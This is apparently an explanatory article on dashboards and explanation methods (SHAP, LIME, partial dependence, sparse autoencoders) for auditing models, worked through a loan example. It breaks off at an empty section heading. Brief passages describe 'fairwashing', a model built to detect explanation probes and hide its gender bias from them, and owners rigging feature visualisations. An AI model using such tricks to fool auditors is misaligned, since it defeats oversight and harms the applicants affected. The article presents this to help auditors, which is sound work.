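# Dashboards and interactive visualisations for explaining algorithms to users and auditors

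## What a model dashboard is

A model dashboard is a screen that combines several charts or figures about a computer model, usually with controls to filter or change them. Data scientists use dashboards to find a model's errors before release. Risk officers and auditors use them to check whether a model is reliable and treats groups of people fairly, and researchers have built versions for members of the public who talk to chatbots. Dashboards are needed because most models today are trained on data, so the rules they follow were never written down for people to look up.

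### Models, features and predictions

A model here is a program, usually fitted to data, that turns inputs into a prediction, a ranking or text. Each input is called a feature. A simple model may use one feature, while a sophisticated one may use millions, according to Google's introduction to machine learning.

A bank might want to predict which loan applicants will repay. For each past loan, it records the borrower's features (income, age, length of employment, number of open credit cards) and whether they repaid. A training program then adjusts a model until its predictions fit those outcomes. For each new application, the model produces a score that estimates how likely the applicant is to repay.

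The bank turns a score into a decision by approving applicants who score above a threshold, which a person chooses. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* gives a medical example in which a patient's score stays at 0.95, but the diagnosis changes from ill to healthy when an engineer raises the threshold from 0.94 to 0.97. Similarly, a bank that raises its threshold can reject an applicant it would have approved before, even if the model and the applicant's form stay the same. A chart that explains only the score doesn't show how the threshold affected the decision.

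The loan officer and the applicant are both users of the model. The officer is an operator who works with the score, and the applicant is a person affected by it. An auditor inside or outside the bank checks the model on behalf of others.

### Local and global explanations

A local explanation gives the reasons for one output, such as one applicant's low score. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour over many inputs, such as which features matter most across all applications. The two can differ, since length of employment may hardly matter for most applicants but greatly lower the score of one who changed jobs last month.

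Local and global explanations also suit different tasks. Molnar (2025), in *Methods Overview*, recommends local explanations for odd cases, such as the prediction with the largest error, where the analyst wants to know whether the model failed or someone mislabelled the data. He finds global explanations more useful for improving a model, since they describe average behaviour. An analyst can also compute a global explanation on a subset of the data, which is much of the purpose of a dashboard's filters.

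### Glass-box models and post-hoc explanations

Some models are simple enough for a person to read their parts directly. These are glass-box models. A short decision tree is one, and so is a weighted sum of a few features. Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *InterpretML*, a free software package, offer a more flexible kind, the Explainable Boosting Machine, which has the form

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ)

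Here E[y] is the expected outcome, β₀ a constant starting point, xⱼ the value of feature j, and fⱼ a curve that training has fitted for that feature alone. The link function g converts between the scale of the sum and the scale of the prediction. To score a loan applicant, the program looks up the applicant's income on the income curve and their age on the age curve, does the same for the other features, and adds up the results. The curves themselves are the global explanation. The terms in one applicant's sum are a local explanation, and an exact one, as *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) points out, because the model computes nothing else. (An extended version adds terms for pairs of features that matter in combination.)

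A readable model need not be much less accurate on data of this sort. Nori and colleagues compared their model with four common alternatives on five data sets, including one on credit fraud, using a standard measure of how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones. Their model matched or beat the best alternative on four data sets and came within 0.006 of it on the fifth. But all five were tables with a modest number of columns. A neural network may carry out millions of multiplications for one prediction, too many for a reader to follow.

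When analysts cannot understand a model by reading it, they use a post-hoc explanation, which they compute after the model is trained. Many post-hoc methods use only the model's inputs and outputs. They alter the inputs for a sample of cases and summarise how the predictions change. For instance, an analyst can shuffle the income column among applicants and measure how much the error grows. Other methods produce a feature attribution, a measure of how much a feature pushed an output up or down. LIME and SHAP are the best-known of these.

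The weak point of attributions is faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes. Molnar describes LIME and SHAP as a kind of model on top of the model and doubts that they are suitable for justifying high-stakes decisions. He also warns against separating glass-box and post-hoc methods too sharply. In a linear regression, multiplying each coefficient by the applicant's value and subtracting the average effect gives Shapley values, the same quantities that SHAP computes for opaque models. Dashboard readers need to know whether a bar comes from the model's own arithmetic or from an estimate about it, because the bars look alike either way.

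### A dashboard and its neighbours

Designers have never agreed on what a dashboard is. Stephen Few, who taught dashboard design, defines it narrowly in Perceptual Edge's *There's Nothing Mere About Semantics* as a display for rapidly monitoring current conditions that call for a timely response. He complains that only two of the 28 examples in a well-known book on dashboards meet this definition. In *What Do We Talk About When We Talk About Dashboards?*, Sarikaya, Correll and colleagues (2023) used a broader definition. They collected 83 examples, accepting anything that looked like a dashboard (tiles of simple charts and large numbers) or worked like one (an interactive display of data that updates in real time).

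Most model dashboards fail Few's test, because an analyst may spend an afternoon exploring a fixed set of old cases, and nothing on the screen is urgent. Few proposed "faceted analytical display" for screens like these, but the name never caught on, and people now use "dashboard" in the broad sense. *Dashboard Design Patterns* (Bach, Freeman and colleagues, 2022), which reviewed 144 dashboards, makes the more important point that a dashboard is a curated lens, meaning that someone chose which data it shows and in what form.

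The model card is the format most similar to a dashboard. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed this static report of one or two pages as a companion to every released model. A card records who built the model, what it is for, which uses are out of scope, and how well it performs for different groups, including combinations such as age and sex together. Readers cannot use it to examine a group it doesn't cover. If the bank's card breaks down errors by age and by sex, an auditor cannot check the errors for young women in their first job, whereas a dashboard with filters can show that group. But a card has a date and a fixed text, so two people who cite it mean the same thing. Its quality also depends on its author's diligence. *MetaGAI* (2026) cites an analysis of a large number of cards in which the sections on evaluation and limitations were often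 missing or incomplete. The two formats now overlap, since some researchers have built interactive cards and some dashboards export a static report.

An explanation of a single decision is narrower still. Microsoft gives the example of Taylor, who would have got a loan with $10,000 more in annual income and two fewer open credit cards. This is useful to Taylor, but it doesn't show whether the model is often wrong about people like Taylor, or whether applicants with the same income fared better. Baniecki, Parzych and Biecek (2020) argue in *The Grammar of Interactive Explanatory Model Analysis* that isolated explanations are easily misunderstood because each covers one aspect of a model. Their tool, modelStudio, therefore shows charts of the data, the whole model and single predictions side by side.

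The monitor in the operations room comes closest to Few's idea of a dashboard. It shows whether a service is running by tracking response times, failed requests and server load. These can all look normal while the loan model repeatedly rejects creditworthy applicants.

### The panels of one tool

Microsoft's Responsible AI dashboard, part of its cloud service for machine learning, is a typical general-purpose tool. Microsoft's *Use the Responsible AI dashboard in Azure Machine Learning studio* describes each panel. Suppose the bank loads its loan model and a set of past applications with known outcomes.

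The controls at the top let the analyst define cohorts, which are subgroups of cases that share some characteristic. The analyst can filter by a feature, the model's prediction, the true outcome or the type of error, and then apply the chosen cohort to almost all of the panels below.

The error analysis panel shows where the model goes wrong. The tool fits a small decision tree to the model's mistakes, and the tree splits the applications into groups with more and fewer errors. For each group, the panel reports two figures that are easy to confuse. The error rate is the share of the group's cases that the model got wrong, and the error coverage is the share of all the model's errors that fall in the group. A tiny group can have a very high error rate but low coverage. Fixing its errors would do little for overall accuracy, but anyone concerned with fairness should still examine it.

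The model overview panel shows how well the model performs and whether it performs equally well for different groups. Its table has one row per group and lists measures such as accuracy, false positive rate and selection rate (here, the share of applicants approved). The panel also computes the largest gap between any two groups. The analyst has to define the groups first, so the table does not show disparities between any other groups.

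The data analysis panel shows what the cases look like and how many there are of each type. If the data includes few self-employed applicants, that may be why the model does badly on them.

The global view of feature importance ranks features by their weight across all predictions. The local view shows why an applicant got a particular score and can compare up to five applicants side by side. Another plot shows how an applicant's score would change as the value of a single feature varies.

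The counterfactual panel generates explanations like Taylor's, which identify the smallest change to the application that would have reversed the prediction. The analyst can also enter changes by hand and see what the model then predicts.

The last panel, causal analysis, differs from the others because it estimates how changing a feature in the world would affect the real outcome, not the model's prediction. Entering a higher income on the form may raise a borrower's score, but this panel estimates whether actually having a higher income would make the borrower more likely to repay. It does so from historical data alone, without an experiment.

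The tool handles only models that work on tabular data and displays at most 5,000 cases, so a large bank must draw a sample, which may contain only a few cases from small groups. Microsoft's list of intended readers includes data scientists, product managers, risk officers and people who review models with regulators. It mentions loan applicants only as people to whom a provider might pass on an explanation.

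ExplainerDashboard is a free alternative with many of the same functions. It is advertised on PyPI, the index of Python software, as a tool for non-specialists as well as data scientists. Its seven default tabs, according to explainerdashboard's *ExplainerTabs*, include feature importances, a model summary, individual predictions and a what-if page. None is devoted to fairness between groups or to causal effects, so the choice of tool partly determines what an auditor will think to examine.

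### What a display can draw on

The data analysis and causal panels describe past cases and the world outside the model. These screens draw their information about the model itself mostly from two sources, and some newer displays add a third.

Results on test cases are the simplest information on a model dashboard. The analyst counts how often the model's predictions match known outcomes. This doesn't require knowing how the model works, but it does require suitable cases. *CredWise* (2026) describes a credit-risk dashboard whose makers trained the model on data from 2007 to 2016, tuned it on data from 2017 and kept the 2018 data for the final test, so that the dashboard's figures reflect cases new to the model. Even with a careful split, lending data doesn't show whether people the bank didn't lend to would have repaid.

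Explanations computed about the model are the other common source, and they vary in strength. Anyone can check a counterfactual by feeding the altered application to the model, but there is no such direct test for an attribution. CredWise shows its predictions, SHAP explanations and test results separately in one interface, so readers can at least tell them apart.

The newer displays draw on the model's internal state. A neural network turns its input into a long series of intermediate numbers before it produces an output, and researchers can look for patterns in those numbers that stand for something recognisable. These patterns are internal features, as distinct from input features. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained simple classifiers on the intermediate numbers of an open chatbot to estimate what it had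 encoded about a user's age, gender, education and social status, and displayed the estimates next to the conversation. LIME and SHAP, by contrast, can work from inputs and outputs alone. Huang, Yeh and colleagues (2026) centre their survey, *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity*, on this difference.

Probing a network directly appeals to auditors because the tests they think to run may miss rare but serious faults. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) expects that probing would help to find them. But finding information inside a network does not explain its output. If the bank used a neural network and an auditor found the applicant's gender encoded inside it, the network might still not use that information. Huang and colleagues give the same warning about hiring models. To find out whether the network uses the information, the auditor has to alter the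 internal numbers and see whether the output changes, which requires a level of access that outsiders often lack.

### For whom, and to what effect

Huang and colleagues list eleven interfaces of this internal kind, only three of them for lay users. *The AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator* (2026), a framework for testing AI systems under a regulator's supervision, gives each profession its own view of the same evidence. But an applicant, a loan officer and an auditor might need more than different views, since they may be asking about different things.

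It is also unclear whether the dashboard helps any of them. In *Dashboard for Machine Learning Models in Health Care*, Bagais and Wojtusiak built a clear three-part dashboard and applied it to a model that predicts heart disease. Most of the 15 survey respondents agreed that the charts gave them a better understanding of the model than other methods they had encountered, though two comments described the dashboard as not useful. These answers are opinions about understanding, whereas *Explainability Assistant* (2026) also tests it, using a dashboard for an energy-consumption model. Participants find a prediction, name the feature that contributed most and work out how a different indoor temperature would change the prediction, before saying whether they feel they understand the system. Oversight requires still more, because someone has to notice a fault in the model, find its cause and get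 it corrected. Two questions therefore apply to any model dashboard: whom does it serve, and does it improve their understanding or oversight of the model?

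## What the charts compute and where they mislead

A dashboard's usefulness depends first on what its charts compute. Most charts use a few steps of arithmetic, which a reader can follow on the bank's loan model. Software usually carries out these steps correctly, but a chart can still mislead readers about the model because the number it shows often measures something narrower than what they want to know.

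### Error rates by group

The simplest chart counts mistakes. Suppose the bank tests its model on 1,000 past applicants whose outcomes it knows, and the model is wrong about 90 of them. The overall error rate is 9%. A breakdown by length of employment looks quite different:

| Group | Applicants | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year or more in the job | 800 | 40 | 5% |
| Less than a year in the job | 200 | 50 | 25% |
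| All | 1,000 | 90 | 9% |

The overall error rate is an average weighted by group size, so it stays close to the rate of the larger group. Applicants new to their jobs make up a fifth of the total but account for 50 of the 90 errors. If they made up half of all applicants, the overall rate would rise to 15% without any change to the model.

Tables that compare error rates across groups can also mislead. A single error rate combines rejections of applicants who would have repaid with loans to applicants who defaulted. Two groups can therefore both show 10% when the bank wrongly rejects people in one and wrongly approves people in the other. Rates for small groups are also less certain. With 50 errors among 200 applicants, the table shows 25%, and the long-run rate plausibly lies between 20% and 31% (a 95% confidence interval). With 5 errors among 20 applicants, the table shows the same 25%,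 but the interval runs from 11% to 47%.

Dividing the data differently can even reverse a trend, an effect called Simpson's paradox. Cech, Kohlros and colleagues give an example in *A Dashboard for Simplifying Machine Learning Models*, using a data set on students' lessons. Across all students, performance seemed to improve with the number of lessons taken. But individually, students who started strong got worse, and only those who started weak improved. The dashboard searches for such reversals and lists them beside its ranking of features, to warn users against treating the number of lessons as a good predictor.

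### Permutation importance

A group table shows where the model fails, but not which features it uses. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman proposed a way to rank them, now known as permutation importance. The analyst first measures the model's error on a set of applications. A program then shuffles the income column, so that each applicant gets someone else's income and keeps everything else, and runs the model again. The rise in error is the importance of income. In the notation of Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, slightly simplified:

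VIⱼ = Σᵢ [ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ′)) − L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)) ]

Here f(xᵢ) is the model's prediction for applicant i, yᵢ the true outcome, L the penalty for a wrong prediction, and xᵢ′ the same application with a shuffled value for feature j. If shuffling income raises the number of errors from 90 to 210, income has an importance of 120 errors. If shuffling age raises it only to 95, age has an importance of 5. The method works for any model and needs no retraining.

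Permutation importance measures how much a feature helps accuracy, but a model can use a feature that doesn't help. Molnar, König and colleagues (2020), in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, trained a model on 20 columns of random numbers to predict another random number. The model relied on chance patterns in the training data. On fresh test data, permutation importance showed all 20 columns as irrelevant, because shuffling a useless column can't make predictions worse, but the average size of the SHAP attributions showed which columns the model was using. An auditor therefore can't conclude from a permutation score near zero that a loan model doesn't use gender.

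### Partial dependence and individual curves

Importance scores have no direction. They don't show whether a higher income raises or lowers the score. For that, most dashboards offer a partial dependence plot, which Jerome Friedman introduced in 2001. The program sets every applicant's income to $20,000, leaves their other features alone, and averages the model's scores. It repeats this for $30,000, $40,000 and so on, and joins the averages with a line:

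PDⱼ(x) = (1/N) Σᵢ f(x, xᵢ,₋ⱼ)

N is the number of applicants, x is the value the program enters for feature j, and xᵢ,₋ⱼ denotes applicant i's values for all the other features.

The averaging can hide opposite effects in different groups. Suppose that, as age increases, the score rises from 0.2 to 0.8 for the half of applicants who are employed and falls from 0.8 to 0.2 for the half who are self-employed. The average is 0.5 at every age, so the line is flat. A reader would conclude that age makes no difference, although it makes a large difference to every applicant's score.

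Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, proposed drawing one line for each case instead. Averaging these individual conditional expectation curves gives the partial dependence line. To show the difference, Goldstein and colleagues simulated 1,000 cases in which one feature raised or lowered the outcome by the same amount, depending on the sign of another feature. When they fitted a model made of many decision trees, its partial dependence line was almost flat, but the individual curves formed a clear cross.

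The same thing happened with real data on Boston house prices, where the average line for the age of homes was largely flat. When Goldstein and colleagues started all the individual curves from the same point and coloured them by number of rooms, predicted prices rose with age in districts of larger homes and fell in districts of smaller ones. With many thousands of cases, the curves run together, so a tool has to plot only a sample.

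### Shapley values

An applicant usually wants to know about one score. To explain it, SHAP uses an idea from game theory. Lloyd Shapley devised a rule for sharing out what a team of players earns together, according to what each player adds. In SHAP the players are features, and the amount to share out is the difference between the applicant's score and the average score. Galinkin (2022), in *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods*, gives the rule, which for n features is

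φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out feature i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The term v(S) is the program's expected score when only the features in S are known. The last bracket is therefore the change in expected score from adding feature i to S. The fraction with the factorials is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i.

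With two features, the calculation fits in a small table. Suppose the average score is 0.30. The expected score rises to 0.50 if we know only the applicant's income, to 0.40 if we know only their job, and to 0.80 if we know both.

| Order | Income adds | Job adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20 | 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 |
| Job first | 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40 | 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.20 |

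Income gets 0.30 and the job gets 0.20. Together with the starting point of 0.30, they add up to the score of 0.80.

A waterfall plot shows this as a staircase that starts at 0.30, rises to 0.60 with a bar for income, and then rises to 0.80 with a bar for the job. A force plot puts the same numbers on one horizontal line. Red arrows pointing right show features that raise the score, and blue arrows pointing left show features that lower it. They meet at the final score of 0.80, although this applicant has only red arrows.

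Neither plot shows how the features work together. Income alone adds 0.20 and the job alone adds 0.10, so the remaining 0.20 of the rise comes only from having both. The rule splits that equally between them. A reader who sees "job: +0.20" may think the job adds 0.20 for anyone, although it adds only 0.10 without the income. The expected score for income alone was also 0.50, not the 0.60 shown as a step in the waterfall.

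The full calculation covers every combination of features, which is 128 for seven features and more than a million for twenty. Tools therefore use a sample of the combinations or shortcuts designed for particular kinds of model.

LIME produces a similar-looking bar chart by a different method. It generates many altered copies of the application and obtains the loan model's score for each. It then fits a simple model, such as a weighted sum of a few features, to those scores, with copies closer to the original counting more. The bars show the weights in the simple model, so they describe the loan model only as well as the simple model approximates it near that applicant.

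### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation like Taylor's, with its extra $10,000 and two fewer credit cards, comes from a search. The program looks for the application x′ that is closest to the real application x and scores at or above the bank's threshold t:

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≥ t

Suppose the threshold is 0.60 and an applicant scores 0.48. With $10,000 more income the score would be 0.56, and with two fewer cards it would be 0.53. Both changes together would raise it to 0.62, and three more years in the same job would alone raise it to 0.61. Both of these options pass the threshold, but which is the smaller change depends on d, the measure of distance, and someone had to decide how many dollars count as much as one card or one year. Two tools that measure distance differently can therefore correctly give the same applicant different advice.

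A counterfactual is easy to check, but it doesn't give the main reason for a rejection. If a past default took away most of the applicant's score, a program that is allowed to change only income and cards won't mention the default. The counterfactual also stops being reliable when the bank moves its threshold or retrains its model. Galinkin sees counterfactuals as a possible way forward, but says existing methods for generating them have their own weaknesses and biases.

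### Faithfulness

An attribution is faithful if it matches what the model computes. Nobody can test this directly, so researchers use substitutes. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) points out the limits of two of them. One is to compare the attributions with the true importance of each feature, which researchers rarely know outside artificial examples. The other is to remove the features with the highest attributions, retrain the model and measure how much accuracy drops. An outside auditor usually can't retrain the model, and retraining produces a different model from the one being audited.

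Even a perfectly faithful chart can mislead. A partial dependence line, for example, may correctly show the model's average prediction at each value of an input, but a reader may mistake it for how the prediction would change for a typical applicant.

### Applicants who could not exist

Shuffling one column, or setting it to the same value for everyone, breaks its connection with the other columns. Hooker and Mentch give the example of a medical model that includes gender and pregnancy. After shuffling, the program evaluates the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women. In the loan data, shuffling length of employment produces 22-year-olds with thirty years in the same job. The training data contained no such people, so the model's scores for them are unreliable, but the final average gives those scores the same weight as the rest.

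Hooker and Mentch tested permutation importance on simulated data in which they knew the true effect of each of ten features. When all the features were independent, a linear model, a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) and a neural network all gave the right ranking. They then gave the first two features a correlation of 0.9. The linear model kept the right ranking, but for the forest and the network, permutation importance placed the two correlated features above three others with exactly the same effect, and frequently above one with a larger effect. A forest has no nearby cases for the impossible combinations that permutation creates, so it averages outcomes from distant ones, and the resulting jump in the prediction looks like importance.

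One remedy is to change each applicant's value only slightly. Accumulated local effects plots divide the range of a feature into small intervals, as *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) describes in its survey of such charts. For each interval, the program takes only the applicants who fall inside it, compares their scores with the feature set to each end of the interval, and averages the differences. It then adds up the averages from left to right. The 22-year-old with one year in the job might move between zero and two years, but never to thirty. *TWICE* (2026), a study of wages, uses these plots alongside partial dependence because age and length of employment rise together. The plots still show averages, so they can hide opposite effects just as partial dependence does.

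Hooker and Mentch recommend other remedies, including retraining the model without a feature, or shuffling the feature's values only among similar cases. These require extra modelling and aren't always what an analyst wants. Molnar and colleagues note that odd combinations of feature values are the right test for someone who wants to know how the model behaves outside its usual data, such as an engineer checking for strange failures.

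A dishonest bank could also use impossible applicants to hide bias. LIME and many versions of SHAP run the model on altered applications, some of which look unlike any real one. A bank could build a model that detects these and ignores gender when scoring them, but uses gender for real applicants, so that the explanation shows no sign of gender bias. Galinkin reviews research in which models fooled explanation methods, and mentions the term "fairwashing" for passing off a biased model as fair in this way.

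### Credit for features that overlap

If the bank's form records both annual and monthly income, the two columns contain the same information, and the charts have to divide income's contribution between them.

Hooker and Mentch prove that in a linear model fitted by least squares, with squared error as the penalty, a feature's permutation importance is proportional to the square of its coefficient. If the model splits the weight of income evenly between the two columns, each has half the original coefficient and a quarter of the original importance, so the two bars together add up to only half the original bar. Correlation makes features look too unimportant here, whereas it made them look too important in the forests above, and a reader can't tell from the chart alone which has happened.

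Shapley values always add up to the same total, but their ranking can change when one column can be worked out from another. In the earlier example, income got 0.30 and the job 0.20. If the data has two income columns, each of which can be calculated from the other, each gets 0.13 and the job gets 0.23. The job now has the longest bar, although the applicant and the score are the same. An analyst can avoid this by treating the two columns as one feature before the calculation.

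Partial overlap is harder to handle because v(S) depends on a choice. The model can't score an incomplete application, so the program has to fill in the missing features. It can draw their values from all applicants (the marginal approach) or only from applicants who resemble this one in the known features (the conditional approach). Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, write that this choice is often the most consequential one in Shapley methods and that the two approaches agree only when features are independent.

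Suppose a model uses income but ignores postcode. The average score is 0.30, and this applicant scores 0.80. The marginal approach gives income 0.50 and postcode nothing. But people in the applicant's postcode tend to be well paid, and their average score is 0.60, so the conditional approach gives income 0.35 and postcode 0.15. An auditor checking whether the model uses postcode needs the marginal result, but the conditional result may be more useful to one who suspects that income is standing in for postcode. Few dashboards label the chart clearly enough for a reader to tell which approach it uses.

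### Methods that disagree

Each method is built on different choices, so two methods can explain the same score differently. Krishna and colleagues named this the disagreement problem. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, all of whom worked with explanation methods, 21 had often run into it. The interviewees minded when explanations differed in the top features, their order or their direction. One had seen an explanation in which bankruptcy counted towards a loan denial and another in which it counted against the same denial. Differences in the numbers didn't bother them, because LIME and SHAP use different scales.

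Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on four data sets. For a neural network trained on criminal records with seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for several defendants. On the German Credit data, which describe 1,000 loan applicants with twenty features, the methods generally disagreed more. For news articles, where every word is a feature, most pairs placed fewer than a tenth of the top words in the same position. On images, LIME and a version of SHAP agreed closely about large regions, but methods that rate single pixels hardly agreed at all.

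Part of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. Some of the six report a slope, meaning how fast the score changes with a feature. Others multiply the slope by the applicant's own value, or otherwise measure a contribution to the score. In the tests on criminal records, methods of the same kind agreed well, but methods of different kinds did not. For example, suppose a linear loan model adds 0.05 to the score for every extra $10,000 of income and 0.02 for every extra year in the job. An applicant has an average income but has been in the job ten years longer than average. The slopes correctly rank income first, at 0.05 against 0.02, while the contributions, measured from the average, correctly rank time in the job first, at 0.20 against zero.

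Some of what these charts show is random noise. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) compared explanations of a fixed model before and after grouping one feature into bins. Binning changed the sizes of the attributions but hardly changed their rankings. For LIME, running the method again changed the ranking more than binning did, because each run uses a new random set of altered copies of the input. The study used one data set and one family of models, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens elsewhere. Still, running LIME several times takes little effort, and a ranking that changes between runs shouldn't go into an audit.

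Practitioners have no settled way to choose when explanations disagree. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. A third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's theory or publication date, and in almost another third, people said one explanation better matched their intuition. Choosing by intuition is more worrying, because it discards the explanation that might have revealed something unexpected about the model. The paper's often-repeated figure, that 86% of people use arbitrary rules or have no answer, comes from 12 of 14 respondents.

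*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains the model itself so that explanation methods agree more. This makes the dashboard tidier, but two methods that both test the model on impossible applicants can agree and both be wrong about the model. Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues (2026) leave the disagreement visible in *XALIGN*, which displays LIME and two versions of SHAP next to rules extracted from the same random forest. They tried it on the German Credit data. A reader can find and investigate ranges of values that appear in many rules but get hardly any attribution. They warn that a rule's frequency doesn't show how many applicants it affects.

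Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which method is correct is usually a mistake. Every method depends on assumptions, and they propose a ten-item checklist for reporting those assumptions with each result. Their argument is persuasive for slopes and contributions, which measure different things, but it doesn't justify an explanation that changes when someone runs the same program twice.

### The model and the world

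A partial dependence plot shows how a model's prediction changes with an input, which may differ from how the real outcome would change. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches* (2021), a survey, credits partial dependence with a "clear and causal interpretation" and illustrates it with a plot for credit scores. The interpretation is causal only in the narrow sense that changing the input changes the prediction. Suppose the plot shows scores falling as the number of open credit cards rises. This may be because people in financial trouble open more cards. An applicant who closes two cards will get a better score but may be exactly as likely to default as before, because closing them won't end the trouble. Sarpong and Commey note that attributions have a causal meaning only under assumptions that analysts rarely state and that hold even more rarely.

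A model can rely on a feature that has no relation to the outcome, which statisticians call a suppressor variable. Suppose the form includes the account balance on the day of application and the number of days since payday. The number of days has nothing to do with repayment, but a balance of $2,000 the day before payday suggests more savings than the same balance the day after, so a good model uses the number of days to correct the balance. The partial dependence line for days since payday then slopes upwards, and a reader could conclude that people who apply long after payday are more reliable. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) works through a case of this kind and finds that a simple plot of average outcomes against the suppressor is flat. Comparing the two plots is an easy way to catch the mistake.

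A chart can also describe a model accurately but mislead users about the data, if the model fits the data badly. Molnar and colleagues trained three models on the same simulated data, for which they knew the true curves. The linear model's plots showed straight lines where the true curves bent. The random forest had fitted the noise in its training data, so its plots were jagged. Only the support vector machine's plots came close to the true curves.

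### Pictures of a network's internals

The newer displays that draw on a network's internal state have similar problems. A common way to find out what a neuron in a language model responds to is to list the sentences that activate it most. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tried this on BERT, an early language model from Google, in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. The top sentences for neuron 221 were all questions about the meaning of songs when the sentences came from Quora, a question-and-answer website. When they came from Wikipedia, the top ones began with dates, and when they came from novels, the top ones described someone taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. Anyone who saw only one of these lists would have had a convincing but wrong account of the neuron.

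Bolukbasi and colleagues then checked how common this was. Two people looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether each set held top examples or random sentences. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top examples for neurons and in 14% of the random sets. So the patterns were real, but they changed with the source of the text, and each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across four data sets. Random combinations of neurons gave patterns as often as single neurons. This is partly because BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences at the far end of almost any direction have something in common. Bolukbasi and colleagues advised testing every interpretation on several data sets.

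Researchers often study networks that classify images with feature visualisation, in which a program starts from random noise and adjusts the picture until it activates a chosen neuron as strongly as possible. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed in *Don't trust your eyes* that the owner of a network can make these pictures depict anything. They added a small circuit that distinguishes natural photographs from artificial pictures, much as the loan model recognises altered applications. A neuron still responded to feathers in photographs, but its visualisation could show a doughnut. When they did this to a whole layer, the network's accuracy fell by only 0.4 percentage points.

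The more serious finding came from a network that nobody had tampered with. Geirhos and colleagues compared how it processed photographs of a class, such as cats, with how it processed the visualisation for that class. In the first two thirds of the layers, the network's processing of the visualisation was about as similar to its processing of cat photographs as its processing of unrelated photographs was. They also proved that knowing which inputs activate a neuron most and least is not enough to predict how a neuron in an unknown network responds to other inputs. They recommend using the visualisations to form ideas and other methods to confirm them.

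Since then, many researchers have moved from single neurons to sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite the model's intermediate numbers as a sum of a few features, chosen from a list of many thousands. Another language model usually labels each feature by reading its top examples, so the old illusion can return on a larger scale. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) takes its title from a mismatch between a feature's label and the text that activates it, and treats automatic labels as hypotheses at best.

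Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested the method on artificial data built from 3,200 known internal features. In the more realistic of two versions, four autoencoder designs all reproduced the data fairly well, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features and the best recovered 43%. On real language models, they compared trained autoencoders with versions whose key parts they had held at or near random values. The standard interpretability score for the features was 0.90 for the trained versions and 0.87 for the restricted ones. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a display shows anything the model has learned.

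Human checking catches some of what automatic scores miss. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a dashboard that three experts each used to sort all 16,384 internal features in one layer of an open model, Gemma-2-9B. The experts judged between 45% and 51% to have good explanations. Most of the rest had no coherent pattern. On a smaller set that one of the researchers labelled with an AI model's help, sorting by automatic scores alone wrongly classed 58% of these patternless features as well explained. Some labels looked fine by themselves, and their faults appeared only when features were compared. For example, one feature responded to words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not to "state", which had its own feature.

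The totals from *DECODE* are rough, however. Each expert inspected only about a hundred internal features closely enough to reach a final category, and a program extended their judgements to the rest, with much lower accuracy.

### Glass-box models

Many of these problems come from explaining a model after the fact, and a model that needs no such explanation avoids them. The case for using one is strong with tabular data. Molnar and colleagues recommend starting with simple models and list studies in which simple models did about as well as complex ones, including for credit scoring. Cech and colleagues used their dashboard to replace a random forest with a small decision tree that needs only 2 of 19 features and did about 1% worse. A loan officer can follow such a tree by hand. Reading it directly involves no sampling noise, no competing explanation methods and no approximation that has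 to be tested for faithfulness.

But people can misread even a readable model. With the two income columns from the earlier example in comparable units, a model that gives each a weight of 0.3 makes exactly the same predictions as one that gives annual income 0.9 and monthly income −0.3. In the second model, the bank seems to penalise people for earning more each month. The chart shows the model's weights accurately, but this reading is wrong because nobody's monthly income can rise while their annual income stays the same.

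The scale can also mislead, because equal bars can represent very different changes in probability. When an Explainable Boosting Machine adds up its terms in log-odds, an increase of 1 on the income curve raises one applicant's probability from 0.50 to 0.73 but another's only from 0.95 to 0.98.

A model is harder to keep simple when the effect of one feature depends on another. A single curve for age can't describe a score that rises with age for employees and falls for the self-employed. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) proposes glass-box models with different curves for different regions of the data. These can show both trends, but the reader has more curves to study and has to know which one applies.

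A glass-box model doesn't settle the causal question either, since its weight for credit cards shows how they enter the bank's calculation, not what would happen if someone closed an account. Its curves also don't show how often the model is wrong about people who are new in their job, so the bank still needs the group error table.

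## Explaining to users and explaining to auditors

A designer has to decide whom a display is for before choosing what to put on it, because a display can be accurate and still not help the person reading it. An applicant whom the bank has refused can do little with a table of error rates by length of employment. That table is more useful to an auditor, who learns little about the bank from one applicant's counterfactual.

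### Roles around a model

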